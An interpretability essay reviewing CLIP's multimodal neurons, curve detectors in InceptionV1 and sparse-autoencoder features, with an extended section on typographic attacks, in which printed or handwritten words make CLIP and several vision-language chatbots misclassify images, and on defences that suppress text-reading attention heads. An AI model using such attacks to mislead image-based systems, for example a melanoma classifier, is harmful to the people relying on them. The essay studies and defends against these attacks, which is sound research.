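Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied a transformer version of CLIP, which has a different design from RN50x4. They found that simple ablation can be misleading in this model. A neuron may seem unimportant when removed because many neurons carry overlapping information and later layers can compensate for its absence, which researchers call self-repair.

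Their solution was to isolate one route by which a neuron affects the output. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the image. The second-order effect of neuron $n$ is what reaches the output through those later attention layers alone:

$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{l,h,i} p_i(I)\,a_i^{l,h}(I)\;P\,W^{l,h}\,w_n.$$

Here $p_i(I)$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ of image $I$, and $a_i^{l,h}(I)$ is the attention weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ assigns to that position. The remaining terms are fixed weights that carry the neuron's contribution to the output. CLIP's output can be compared directly with text, so $\phi_n$ can be too.

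The researchers replaced these effects with their averages over about 5,000 images for all neurons in one layer at once, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6 per cent. When they replaced the neurons' activations with their averages instead, which lets later layers respond to the change, accuracy was 52.3 per cent. The more complete intervention did less damage, as expected if later layers compensate for some of it. A weak result from ablating the Spider-Man neuron would therefore be hard to interpret.

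Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2 per cent of images, which resembles the selectivity that Goh and colleagues described. But when Gandelsman and colleagues matched the effects to words, individual neurons often corresponded to several unrelated things. One pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car. A neuron in a CLIP model can therefore have a selective effect on the output without having a single meaning. The result does not show that neuron 244 has a second meaning, because the neurons studied come from the middle and later layers of a different architecture.

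Gandelsman and colleagues then used the neurons' descriptions to predict CLIP's mistakes. If the neurons that help CLIP tell dogs from deer also respond to some unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog might make CLIP choose "deer". They had a language model describe scenes with such objects and an image generator draw them. On average, CLIP misclassified 22.7 per cent of the dog pictures, compared with 0.3 per cent when the objects came from the descriptions of random neurons. For four other pairs of categories, the rate was between 5.3 and 8.0 per cent, compared with at most 1.3 per cent for random neurons.

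Most of the attacks failed, so the descriptions are far from a full account of how CLIP classifies images. Still, an error on a new picture is harder to predict than a rise in one score on a blank image, and the comparison with random neurons suggests the successes are unlikely to be luck.

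## Typographic attacks and what they show about the CLIP neurons

Three years before Gandelsman and colleagues generated their misleading pictures, Goh and colleagues fooled CLIP by attaching handwritten paper labels to everyday objects, each naming a different object. CLIP recognized a Granny Smith apple on its own, but classified it as an iPod with near certainty when it had a label reading "iPod". The researchers called this a typographic attack.

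The typographic attacks have their own section in the neuron article, though accounts of this work sometimes describe them as a weakness noticed later. According to the article's contribution notes, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that the model was learning to read. When the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford proposed typographic attacks as a line of research. Chelsea Voss then tested them on CLIP's zero-shot classifier and on linear probes, confirmed that they worked, and wrote the section.

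The team already knew that text influenced CLIP's answers, so the attacks mainly measured how strong that influence was. The article presents the attacks as an idea that came from the neurons, which respond so strongly to text that handwriting might be enough to mislead the model. The attacks' success would prove more if the neurons had been the team's only clue.

### Eight copies of a word

To measure how often typographic attacks succeed, the team added the same text eight times, in one font and at fixed positions, to each of 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. An attack succeeded if the target category became the classifier's first choice. Images that the classifier had already put in that category did not count. Without added text, the classifier labelled 74.2 per cent of the images correctly.

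The results for four of the attacks on the linear probe were:

| Printed text | Target category | Source of the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| trash | waste container | neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | category names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| dollar signs | piggy bank | neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The highest attack success rate that Goh and colleagues report is 97 per cent, for an attack that changed about 7 per cent of the pixels.

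The content of the printed words must matter. The words also hide parts of the object, which could cause mistakes by itself, but hiding part of a dog would hardly make a classifier choose "waste container" 95 per cent of the time. Some pictures were also easy to attack. In one example, the classifier gave "Chihuahua" only 17.5 per cent before the attack and spread much of the rest over other breeds. After "pizza" was printed on the picture, it gave "pizza" 83.7 per cent and "Chihuahua" 1.5 per cent.

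Eight printed copies add more text to an image than one handwritten label, but digital text seems to be a fair substitute for handwriting. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) compared photographs of handwritten attacks with versions that had no text or digital text. An earlier version of their paper, *SCAM* (2025), reports that the digital attacks closely resemble the handwritten ones.

The linear-probe results also provide some evidence about meaning, which zero-shot results can't provide as easily. In zero-shot classification, the description contains the word "pizza", so a model that only recognized letters might choose it by matching them. The linear probe has no category names to match, so the printed word "trash" can determine the prediction only by exciting activations that the probe learned to associate with waste containers. The category's name also doesn't include the word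 "trash".

However, ImageNet photographs sometimes contain writing, so the probe could have learned the word "trash" as a separate cue if it appeared on enough of the bins in the training photographs. This seems much less likely for "meow", since few photographs of Siamese cats include the word.

### Words from neurons and words from a list

The team found its attack texts in two ways. For the piggy bank, waste container and Siamese cat attacks, it looked through CLIP's neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to particular text. For instance, a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. For the rifle, pizza, radio, iPod, shark and library attacks, the team searched all the ImageNet category names for short ones that worked as attacks by themselves.

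The second group is not evidence for the description of any particular neuron, because someone who had never looked inside CLIP could have run the same search and found the same words. The first group is better evidence. The researchers used what they had learned about a neuron to choose a text that then changed the model's answer, and a good description of a neuron should make successful predictions like this possible.

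This prediction isn't very demanding, though, because most people asked for a word that might make a computer see a waste container would suggest "trash" fairly quickly. Goh and colleagues also don't say how many neuron-inspired texts they tried without success. We can't tell from the table whether looking at neurons helped, because the team chose the category-name words for their effectiveness, and the three texts from neurons include both the best and the worst result.

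A fairer test would fix a list of target categories and have two groups of people choose a text for each. One group would look at the neurons, and the other would use only common sense. If the first group's attacks succeeded clearly more often, the neurons would have provided information that people did not already have.

### Whether CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that it was too strong to describe these results by saying that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod. He thought CLIP might well register both the apple and the label, and choose "iPod" only because it had to complete a caption with one ImageNet category.

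The percentages make the mistake look more definite than it may be. CLIP's scores for the descriptions become probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. If "iPod" scored 30 and "Granny Smith" scored 25, and no other category came close, the probability of "iPod" would be

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{25}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5}}\approx 99.3\%.$$

The image could match both descriptions well and still produce near certainty for one of them.

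The writer Gwern Branwen replied to Shah with links to demonstrations in which better-worded descriptions made the errors much rarer. Shah accepted these as showing that CLIP does register an apple with a piece of paper on it. The demonstrations are suggestive but informal. "An apple with a label saying iPod" might match the picture better simply because it contains both relevant words, even if CLIP did not distinguish the object from the label. Also offering "an iPod with a label saying apple" would test this.

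A test in the original article suggests that wording does not always help. In the Stroop effect, people are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of a word's ink when the word is the name of a different colour. Goh and colleagues showed CLIP such words and had it complete the sentence "my favorite word, written in the color" with a colour. CLIP made very many errors when the word and the ink did not match, although the sentence clearly refers to the ink. However, CLIP does not follow instructions, and a picture of the word "red" in green ink does partly match a sentence that contains "red".

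In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten labels naming the correct category onto images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the 10,000 test images rose from 87.37 to 100 per cent. Text on the internet tends to be right, so it is hard to call the model's use of it simply a defect. Fort argued that a misleading label should not count as an adversarial attack in the traditional sense.

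Fort's examples with misleading labels fit Shah's view fairly well. A "truck" label on a picture of a cat shifted only part of the probability away from "cat". Fort could also override any label by changing pixels across the image too slightly for a person to notice. Changes confined to the label often failed to produce the category Fort wanted, but in one typical case they weakened the label's influence, and the classification began to reflect the bird underneath.

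These experiments support the prediction that written words strongly affect CLIP's classifications. They do not show whether the words replace the object in CLIP's internal representation or only outweigh it in the final comparison, nor which parts of the network are responsible.

### Which neurons carry the effect

In its announcement, OpenAI described the piggy bank attack as forcing the finance neuron, number 1330, to fire. The researchers carried out the attack by putting dollar signs on a picture of a dog. The dollar signs excite that neuron, but they presumably change the activations of many others too.

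A linear probe makes it easy to see what would settle the matter. Its score for category $c$ is

$$s_c=b_c+\sum_n w_{c,n}\,x_n,$$

where $x_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, $w_{c,n}$ is its weight for that category and $b_c$ is a constant. If the text changes each activation by $\Delta x_n$, the target category overtakes the original winner when

$$\sum_n \big(w_{\text{target},n}-w_{\text{winner},n}\big)\,\Delta x_n > s_{\text{winner}}-s_{\text{target}}.$$

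Each neuron contributes one term to the sum on the left. Suppose "piggy bank" starts 10 points behind and the dollar signs improve its relative score by 12. If the finance neuron supplies 9 of those 12 points, switching it off leaves an improvement of 3, and the attack fails. If it supplies only 1 point and hundreds of other neurons supply the rest, switching it off leaves 11, and the attack still works. With the neuron left on, the attack's success rate would be the same in both cases.

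Goh and colleagues did not publish these contributions or the result of switching off a neuron during an attack. They showed that the neuron responds to the text and that the text changes the answer, but not that the neuron causes the change. It probably contributes something, since it responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, but how much is unknown.

The neuron that led to the waste container attack also responds to necklaces. If that neuron caused most of the attack's effect, printing "trash" on a picture should also make the classifier more likely to choose "necklace", unless other neurons cancelled the change. This would be another check on the neuron's role, and anyone with the model could run it in an afternoon.

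Typographic attacks could also be explained without multimodal neurons. One set of neurons might respond only to objects and another only to writing, and the classifier might count both as evidence for the same category. A misleading word would then cause the same errors. Goh and colleagues wrote that the attacks "only work for models with multimodal neurons", which appears to be wrong.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) provides the counterexample. The researchers trained a small classifier, ResNet18, on ten ImageNet categories with 1,000 pictures each. Half of the pictures had the correct category name printed in a corner. The network got 58.8 per cent right on test pictures printed with randomly chosen category names, compared with 69.9 per cent on pictures without misleading text. It never learned from captions, so a classifier can become vulnerable to written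 words just because they were a useful cue in training.

The same study came much closer to the missing experiment. The researchers used an automatic tool to describe each of 1,024 neurons, and 300 of the descriptions mentioned text, words or letters. They ranked these 300 neurons by how much removing each one hurt accuracy on ordinary validation images, then removed them in turn, starting with the least important. Removing 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points. When the researchers instead ranked all the neurons in this way, the gain was less than one point.

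The comparison shows that the descriptions identified neurons that contributed to the errors, but the gain was less than half of the 11.1 points lost to the misleading text. It fell to 3.1 points when the researchers decided how many neurons to remove without using any misleading pictures. More importantly, these neurons responded to writing, and the experiment did not require them to respond to the corresponding objects too, as a multimodal neuron would. The study shows that this kind of ablation is feasible, but it provides no direct evidence about CLIP.

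### Spelling without meaning

CLIP's image encoder might read a word by recognizing its letters and passing on the spelling, or by connecting the word with the thing it names. Only the second ability would require anything like a multimodal neuron. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found evidence of both abilities.

The first test used only CLIP's image side to match photographs with pictures of printed words, for example a photograph of a playground with the printed word "playground". It chose the right word for 15.58 per cent of photographs in a collection of scenes and 10.58 per cent in ImageNet, while guessing would give well under 1 per cent on either. The image side therefore represents some printed words similarly to the things they name, though CLIP's usual comparison between photographs and text was far more accurate, at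 37.25 and 56.72 per cent.

They then tested whether CLIP could match an image of a printed string to the same string in its text encoder, out of 20,000 candidates. It correctly matched 76.38 per cent of real words and 61.77 per cent of nonsense strings, which were random sequences of letters that it had almost certainly never seen. CLIP can therefore match strings by their spelling, even when they have no meaning. Goh and colleagues also found a few neurons in the last layer that respond to letter patterns such as "-ing", which suggests the same thing.

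Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether they could separate spelling from the other information in CLIP's output. They trained two linear projections, which are grids of weights that map the output to a shorter list of numbers. They trained one to keep information about written text and discard information about objects, and the other to do the reverse. The first produced only 64 numbers, compared with 512 in the original output. With it, accuracy at matching printed words rose to about 92 per cent, while accuracy at classifying ordinary photographs fell to 0.19 per cent.

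The results of the second projection are more relevant to the attacks:

| | Original CLIP | Text removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Photographs without added text | 56.72% | 50.37% |
| Photographs with a printed string | 33.04% | 40.62% |
| Matching printed real words | 76.27% | 1.39% |
| Matching printed nonsense | 61.88% | 0.09% |

The projection nearly eliminated CLIP's ability to read while leaving most of its ability to classify photographs. It also recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to the printed strings. This is good evidence that information about the object is still present in CLIP's output, as Shah suspected.

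The strings in this experiment were random words or nonsense, so most did not name a competing category, but they still reduced accuracy by more than 23 points. Some of this loss may come from the text covering the object, but a neuron for a concept can't explain the effect of a meaningless string. Written text seems to disturb CLIP's classifications generally, as well as push them towards whatever the word names.

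Materzyńska and colleagues cite other work from the same time that found no shared representation of meaning between vision and language in CLIP, and consider it consistent with their own. The claim that nothing is shared seems too strong to draw from their results, given how often the image encoder matched a photograph with the right printed word. It is more plausible that a large part of reading is separate from object recognition and a smaller part is shared.

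A projection acts on the output, after every neuron has contributed to it, so it can't identify the neurons responsible. Also, the model was a vision transformer, not the RN50x4 network that contains neuron 244.

### Switching off the heads that read

Later researchers looked for the responsible components inside such transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses an extra position, called the class token, to collect a summary of the image. Attention heads determine which patches the summary draws on. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether particular heads carry written words into the summary.

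They first used images with a misleading word to train two linear probes on the summary at each layer, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word. Accuracy for objects rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for words stayed low until the second half, then rose sharply. At the last layer, the word probe was more than 99 per cent accurate in every model they tested.

To find the heads behind this rise, the researchers added text near the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches went to that area, as a share of the total. Most heads gave the area no extra attention, but a few gave it much more, and all of these were in the second half of the network. The researchers then switched off heads in order of this score. They kept a head off only if that improved accuracy on attacked images, and they stopped before accuracy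 on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point.

Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images by 16.7 to 22.1 percentage points in the five models. The model with the largest gain rose from 46.7 to 68.8 per cent. It scored about 83 per cent without an attack, so it regained roughly 60 per cent of the accuracy lost to the attack. The researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on this kind of image, so the gains of 9 to 31 points on separate collections of real attacks are more convincing.

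They also adjusted the heads gradually instead of switching them off. The attacks weakened as they made the selected heads attend less to the patches and more to the class token itself, and strengthened when they did the opposite. Together with the ablation, this is strong causal evidence that these heads produce much of the effect, and far more direct evidence than anything in the 2021 article.

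The implications for multimodal neurons are less clear. Switching off a head stops information about written words from reaching later layers, so the attack would weaken whether or not a later neuron combines the word "spider" with photographs of spiders. RN50x4 also consists mostly of convolutional layers, which have no attention heads, so the experiment has no exact counterpart there.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, examined what the heads represent as well as where they attend. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to express each head's output as a combination of learned features. Some features responded to pictures of the same kind of object, and others to pictures that had little in common except similar text. In most heads, the features were overwhelmingly of one type.

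Suppressing the text heads raised average accuracy on one set of attacks from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by one percentage point. The drop was smaller when the researchers suppressed a head only on images where its output was unusually strong.

If most heads specialize in either text or objects, the rival explanation looks quite plausible for these models. But Liu and colleagues averaged the scores of all the features in a head, which could hide a few features that respond to both. A Spider-Man feature that responds to the costume, the comics and the printed name might not look typical of either type. Liu and colleagues also left heads with intermediate scores unclassified.

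A successful defence also doesn't prove that the features mean what they appear to mean, because the heads that matter can evidently be found without a feature that a person can name. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the same group earlier that year, used a similar method but scored the heads with random directions instead of learned features. On the three sets of attacks that both papers used, it did slightly better than the later paper's most similar method, with average accuracies of 71.7, 78.7 and 74.7 per cent compared with 70.8, 75.8 and 71.6.

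These later studies support the 2021 article's broad claim that reading is an identifiable part of how CLIP classifies images. They give much less support to its more specific claim that multimodal neurons make the attacks work. The most direct test would still be to switch off neuron 1330 in RN50x4 while dollar signs are on the picture, and compare the result with switching off other equally active neurons.

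### How vulnerable models are now

Newer versions of CLIP are still easy to mislead. In the earlier of their two papers, Liu and colleagues tested five openly available models on four sets of attacked images. Without a defence, the models labelled between 31 and 53 per cent of the images with the written word and between 46 and 62 per cent with the correct object. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. On one set, the smallest model labelled 44.4 per cent of the images with the written word and the largest 51.1 per cent. With the text heads suppressed, the share of images labelled with the written word fell to between 7 and 31 per cent.

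Typographic attacks also work on specialized models built on CLIP. Hufe and colleagues tested one that classifies photographs of skin lesions and found that adding text to the images reduced its accuracy at detecting melanoma by up to 22 per cent. In the best case, their defence recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Many chatbots that accept images combine an image encoder with a language model, which lets them answer questions about a picture. Liu and colleagues tested seven such models, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, with multiple-choice questions about images that contained misleading text. Their average scores ranged from 44 to 70 per cent. The text may not have caused all the errors, because some of the questions would be difficult without it. The models date from 2025, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems now available.

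Suppressing the text heads helped these models very little. The largest average gain was 1.73 points, and one model improved by only 0.01. The same approach had typically raised the accuracy of the CLIP models by 10 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem. Their method stops text from reaching the class token, but many larger systems also use information from individual patches, so written words can still reach the language model through the patches. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by switching off the selected heads for every patch. However, they had to choose the heads using the first patch as a stand-in for a class token, so they may have missed some that mattered.

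Removing the ability to read would also make many of these systems less useful, since people often want them to read signs, labels and documents. A better solution would let a model read the label on the apple and still classify the object as an apple.

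## Whether a single neuron was the right thing to display

Researchers looking for the components behind typographic attacks moved from single neurons to attention heads and learned features. The group's 2020 article on the curve detectors had already given a reason to ask whether single neurons were the right components to single out there too. The group claimed that the ten curve detectors of mixed3b together span all orientations, but its own plot shows two large gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom.

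In this plot, direction from the centre shows the orientation of a drawn arc, and distance from the centre shows how strongly a neuron responds to that arc, so each neuron appears as a petal. Where there is a gap between petals, an arc at that orientation doesn't strongly excite any of the ten neurons.

The group partly explained the gaps by pointing to "double curve" neurons in the same layer, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations. The claim that mixed3b as a whole covers every orientation may still hold, but only if we count these neurons, which the group had left out of the family. Either curve can produce the same output from a double curve neuron, so a later layer could distinguish the two only by comparing that output with those of other neurons, in which case several neurons represent the curve together.

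### Splitting neurons into features

Suppose a double curve neuron outputs 3 for a curve facing either left or right. A second neuron outputs 2 for the left curve and 0 for the right, and a third does the reverse. The three outputs are (3, 2, 0) for a left curve and (3, 0, 2) for a right curve, so together they distinguish the two curves even though the first neuron's output is the same for both. Researchers call it superposition when a network uses overlapping combinations like these to represent more features than it has neurons.

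A sparse autoencoder searches for such combinations. It approximates a layer's activations at one image position as

$$x \approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $x$ lists the activations, $b$ is a constant list, $d_i$ is a fixed direction (a particular mixture of neurons) and $f_i(x)$ is how much of that direction is present. If $\hat{x}$ is the approximation, training tries to minimize

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

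The first term penalizes inaccuracy. The second penalizes activity, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with few features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied this method to the network's first five layers. For mixed3b, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as neurons and covered only the branch of the layer that contains most of the curve detectors. Gorton had to repair a popular copy of InceptionV1 because small errors in one type of layer significantly changed the network's behavior.

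Gorton then tested the features with the group's drawn arcs. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in several of the gaps. The layer therefore carries information about at least some of the missing orientations, even though no single neuron is a clean detector for them.

A feature in a narrow gap may be just the sum of two neighbouring detectors' outputs, though, since that sum can peak between them. This is less of a worry because the training requires a feature to help describe real activations economically. Evidence that a later neuron, such as a circle detector, has weights that pick out the new feature would be more convincing.

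The double curve neuron 3b:359 split mainly into one feature for each of its two curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of the penalty $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

This supports the idea that 3b:359 represents two separate features, but it isn't conclusive. A larger penalty favours descriptions with less activity whatever the network does, and a single-curve feature can describe an image of one curve with little activity. The experiment shows that the simpler description works, but it doesn't show that later layers treat the two curves separately.

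Another neuron, 3b:376, responds to boundaries, and more strongly when there is fur on one side. It appeared to split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Someone who displayed only the neuron would have had to either leave fur out of its label or overemphasize it.

Gorton described the work as a very early report that offers examples, and thought they reflected a general trend but did not try to defend that systematically. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the method to the next five layers and found features such as animals facing left or right, but also gave examples, not a full catalogue.

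Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all branches of mixed3b together. The feature most concentrated in the curve detectors' branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there, and many other features seemed to draw on several branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, which suggests that curves are unusually tidy.

### One loop of activity

Thomas Fel and colleagues went further in *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026), arguing that neurons and autoencoder features both split up a single continuous structure. Nick Cammarata, a co-author, had labelled the 800 images for the original curve study.

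As an arc turns through a full circle, the layer's activations change gradually and trace a closed loop, with no natural point where one curve feature ends and the next begins. A sparse autoencoder can only represent this loop with separate directions, so it uses many of them, each suited to a narrow range of orientations. On this view, the number of curve features that Gorton found is a property of the autoencoder rather than of InceptionV1.

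Fel and colleagues therefore grouped the directions into blocks:

$$x\approx\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g.$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active blocks, $D_g$ contains the directions in block $g$, and $z_g$ lists how much of each direction is present. The size of $z_g$ indicates whether a concept is present, and its entries indicate which version of the concept it is. The method limits how many blocks are active but lets an active block use all its directions freely. A single block of 16 directions stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation and reproduced the whole loop.

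The researchers then asked how the block encodes orientation. If $m(\theta)$ is its contribution when the curve has orientation $\theta$, it can be written as

$$m(\theta)=m_0+\sum_{\omega\geq 1}\big(u_\omega\cos\omega\theta+v_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big),$$

where $u_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ are lists of fixed numbers. Each value of $\omega$ gives one Fourier mode, the part of the response that repeats $\omega$ times as the curve makes one full turn. The first mode distinguishes every orientation. The second is the same after half a turn, so it can't tell an arch from a bowl, and the third is the same after a third of a turn.

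These three modes accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance in the block's response, or 89 per cent in total. Each mode needs only two dimensions, so the three take up six of the block's 16. The fourth accounted for another 7 per cent, so stopping at three is somewhat arbitrary.

Any response to a rotating curve can be written as a sum of enough modes, so finding some variance in the higher ones means little by itself. The researchers therefore ran a null baseline in which they kept the first mode of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same trained block. The second and third modes then held about 0.04 per cent of the variance each, compared with 18 and 12 per cent for the real input. The higher modes are clearly not a product of noise or of the method.

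That still doesn't favour the loop over separate neurons, because separate neurons would produce higher modes too. In an idealized set of curve detectors that all had the same bell-shaped response to orientation, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ radians, the share of mode $\omega$ would be proportional to $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2}$. For a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the first four modes would hold about 43, 30, 16 and 7 per cent. Fel and colleagues measured similar shares of 44, 26, 17 and 7 per cent in the network's raw response to curves, before the block processed it.

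A better argument for blocks is that they can make descriptions shorter. Specifying which 2 of 100 blocks are active takes about 12 bits, while specifying which 8 of 400 separate directions are active takes about 54. When the researchers measured the full description length, including errors, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. But they made this comparison on DINOv3, a much newer vision model, not on InceptionV1.

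They also tested the method on artificial data made by adding together loops, spheres and other known shapes. The blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each shape, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This is strong evidence that blocks suit data of that kind but, as the researchers acknowledge, it is a hypothesis that a network's activations are also sums of such shapes.

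They describe the analysis of InceptionV1 as purely statistical, but they did intervene on blocks in an image generator, where moving within a "pretzel" block changed the pretzel in the picture. The equivalent for curves would be to move InceptionV1's activations around the loop and check whether the circle and spiral detectors in the next layer respond as predicted.

The second mode also suggests a different explanation for some double curve neurons. A neuron that reads mainly from this mode would respond equally to two curves 180 degrees apart, without combining two separate features. Gorton says only that the two orientations of 3b:359 are very different, so it isn't clear whether this explanation could apply to that neuron.

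### What remains of the ten detectors

None of this undermines the finding that 3b:379 responds to curves. Its response to a drawn arc and the weights leading into it don't depend on how researchers divide up the rest of the layer. If the loop is the right description, 3b:379 responds to one stretch of it.

The claim about the family changes more. We can reasonably say that mixed3b represents curves of every orientation, but not that ten neurons do, and there may be no correct number of curve detectors. This fits the definition of a feature in *Zoom In*, which allowed a combination of neurons to carry one. But the group showcased individual neurons, so a reader could easily have concluded that the network stores curves in ten separate units.

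There is still a case for displaying neurons. InceptionV1 sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron, so the neuron is a real unit of the computation. But the next layer takes weighted sums, so it can use any mixture of neurons as easily as a single one. Neurons are also easier to look up, since anyone with the network can find neuron 379, whereas a learned feature depends on the settings of a second model that someone has to train.

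### People without a neuron of their own

The case for single neurons is weaker in CLIP, as Goh and colleagues made clear in 2021. CLIP represents the vast majority of people it recognizes with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each. The Trump neuron, for example, helps represent Mike Pence. CLIP has no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but a neuron for *Friends* responds to her.

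The few people with their own neuron seem to appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions. The data dates from 2019, and the researchers guessed that data from 2016 would probably have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton. CLIP's other neurons respond to her only weakly and fire more strongly for something else. The difference between her and Trump may therefore lie mostly in how CLIP stores them, not in whether it recognizes them.

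Region neurons vary in the same way. Every CLIP model the researchers examined has an Australia neuron, but some have none for the United Kingdom and seem to represent it with a neuron for Europe instead. RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa, while some other models have only one for the whole continent. Goh and colleagues warned against concluding that CLIP fails to represent a country just because the country has no neuron of its own.

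Some neurons also respond to things that have little to do with each other. The researchers called these neurons "conjoined" because the things often share something superficial. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, and another responds to actors and velociraptors, whose names end alike. Each neuron also responds to the separate meanings in other forms, such as photographs.

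Goh and colleagues offered several possible reasons why different concepts share a neuron. CLIP may have confused the words for them early in training and never fully separated them, or it may still have trouble distinguishing them in some images, such as those with very large lettering. Sharing a neuron may also save space, as in superposition. They could not rule out coincidence, because each concept has so many aspects that some are bound to overlap.

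Neuron 244 could be a milder case of this. It responds to spiders and Spider-Man, which share a word and an emblem, and also to Peter Parker and other heroes and villains from the comics. These could be a single topic or several related features that share a neuron, and a list of the images that excite it isn't enough to tell which.

### Looking for the same concepts with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder might settle whether neuron 244 represents a single concept. If one learned feature responded to the costume, the comics and the printed word, that would support the original description. If the neuron split into a spider feature and a superhero feature, it would look more like the double curve neuron. Researchers have trained many sparse autoencoders on CLIP since 2025, but nobody appears to have published this test for neuron 244 or the Trump neuron.

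In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer version of CLIP. In their examples, the images that most activated a neuron had little in common, while those that most activated a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder shared something clear, such as blond hair, a water background or printed text. The researchers also set individual features to a very high value and recorded which words CLIP then matched to the image. For one feature, CLIP gave nearly all the probability to "dragon".

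Of the 12,000 features tested in one layer, 1,322 had a strong and fairly specific effect. In a sample of a quarter of the layer's neurons and features, the neurons could steer CLIP towards about 50 of 5,000 words and the features towards about 550. Much of this difference arises because the autoencoder has many more features than the layer has neurons, and a similar share of each can steer the output. The dragon result also shows only how the feature affects CLIP's answer. To match the claim about Spider-Man, the feature would have to respond to drawings of dragons and to the printed word "dragon".

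The features most like the 2021 neurons come from *Sparse CLIP* (2026), which builds sparsity into CLIP's training. The images that most strongly activate its "dog" and "cat" features include photographs, abstract logos and written text. A "British" feature responds to currency, buildings and food, and the words that activate it are mostly city names. This closely resembles a region neuron, so RN50x4 is evidently not the only model with features that combine pictures and writing. But training for sparsity may itself encourage such features, and a dog feature is much less surprising than a Spider-Man neuron.

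Failing to find a Spider-Man feature would be hard to interpret, partly because an autoencoder could easily have one that nobody has named. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, far too many to label by hand. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, extracted just over 120 named concepts from CLIP.

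An ordinary sparse autoencoder may also be a poor tool for concepts that span images and text. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with a simple blond-hair classifier trained on CLIP's output. The researchers named each learned feature after the closest word or phrase and checked which features the classifier relied on. The ordinary autoencoder was much worse at identifying the relevant concepts than one trained to align image and text features. The researchers attributed this to the naming step, which works only if images and text share features.

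A multimodal feature could even score badly on the usual measure of success. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* measures how close a neuron comes to having a single meaning by how similar the images that strongly excite it are. It bases its benchmark on a large user study and finds that sparse autoencoders score much better than CLIP's original neurons. But neuron 244 responds to a photograph of a spider, a comic-book panel and a printed word, which don't look alike. Unless the similarity measure captures what they have in common, the neuron would score worse than a feature that responds only to red costumes.

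A good test would therefore start from the concept. Someone could collect photographs, drawings and printed words for Spider-Man, spiders and unrelated superheroes, and see which features of an autoencoder trained on RN50x4's last convolutional layer respond to each. They would need to repeat this with autoencoders of different sizes, since a larger one may split a concept simply because it has more features. They should also switch the features off to see how CLIP's output changes. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) complain in *From What to How* that work on CLIP's learned features has concentrated on what the features encode.

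### Curves and concepts in other models

In 2020 the curve group reported that every vision model they had explored in detail contained curve detectors. They planned three articles, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison between models. The second was *Curve Circuits*, but the comparison does not seem to have appeared. None of the nine articles in the series on InceptionV1 compares curve detectors across models.

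*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) provides the best independent evidence. It trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. It found curve features in the second layer of one transformer, which had been trained on labelled images. When the group's drawn-arc test was repeated on these features, each responded to a particular orientation, and together they covered the full circle.

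This is a stronger result than finding similar-looking neurons in AlexNet, because a transformer has a very different design from InceptionV1 and the researchers measured the responses. But tuning to orientation is only part of the original case. The comparison with angles, for example, showed that the bend in the curve mattered.

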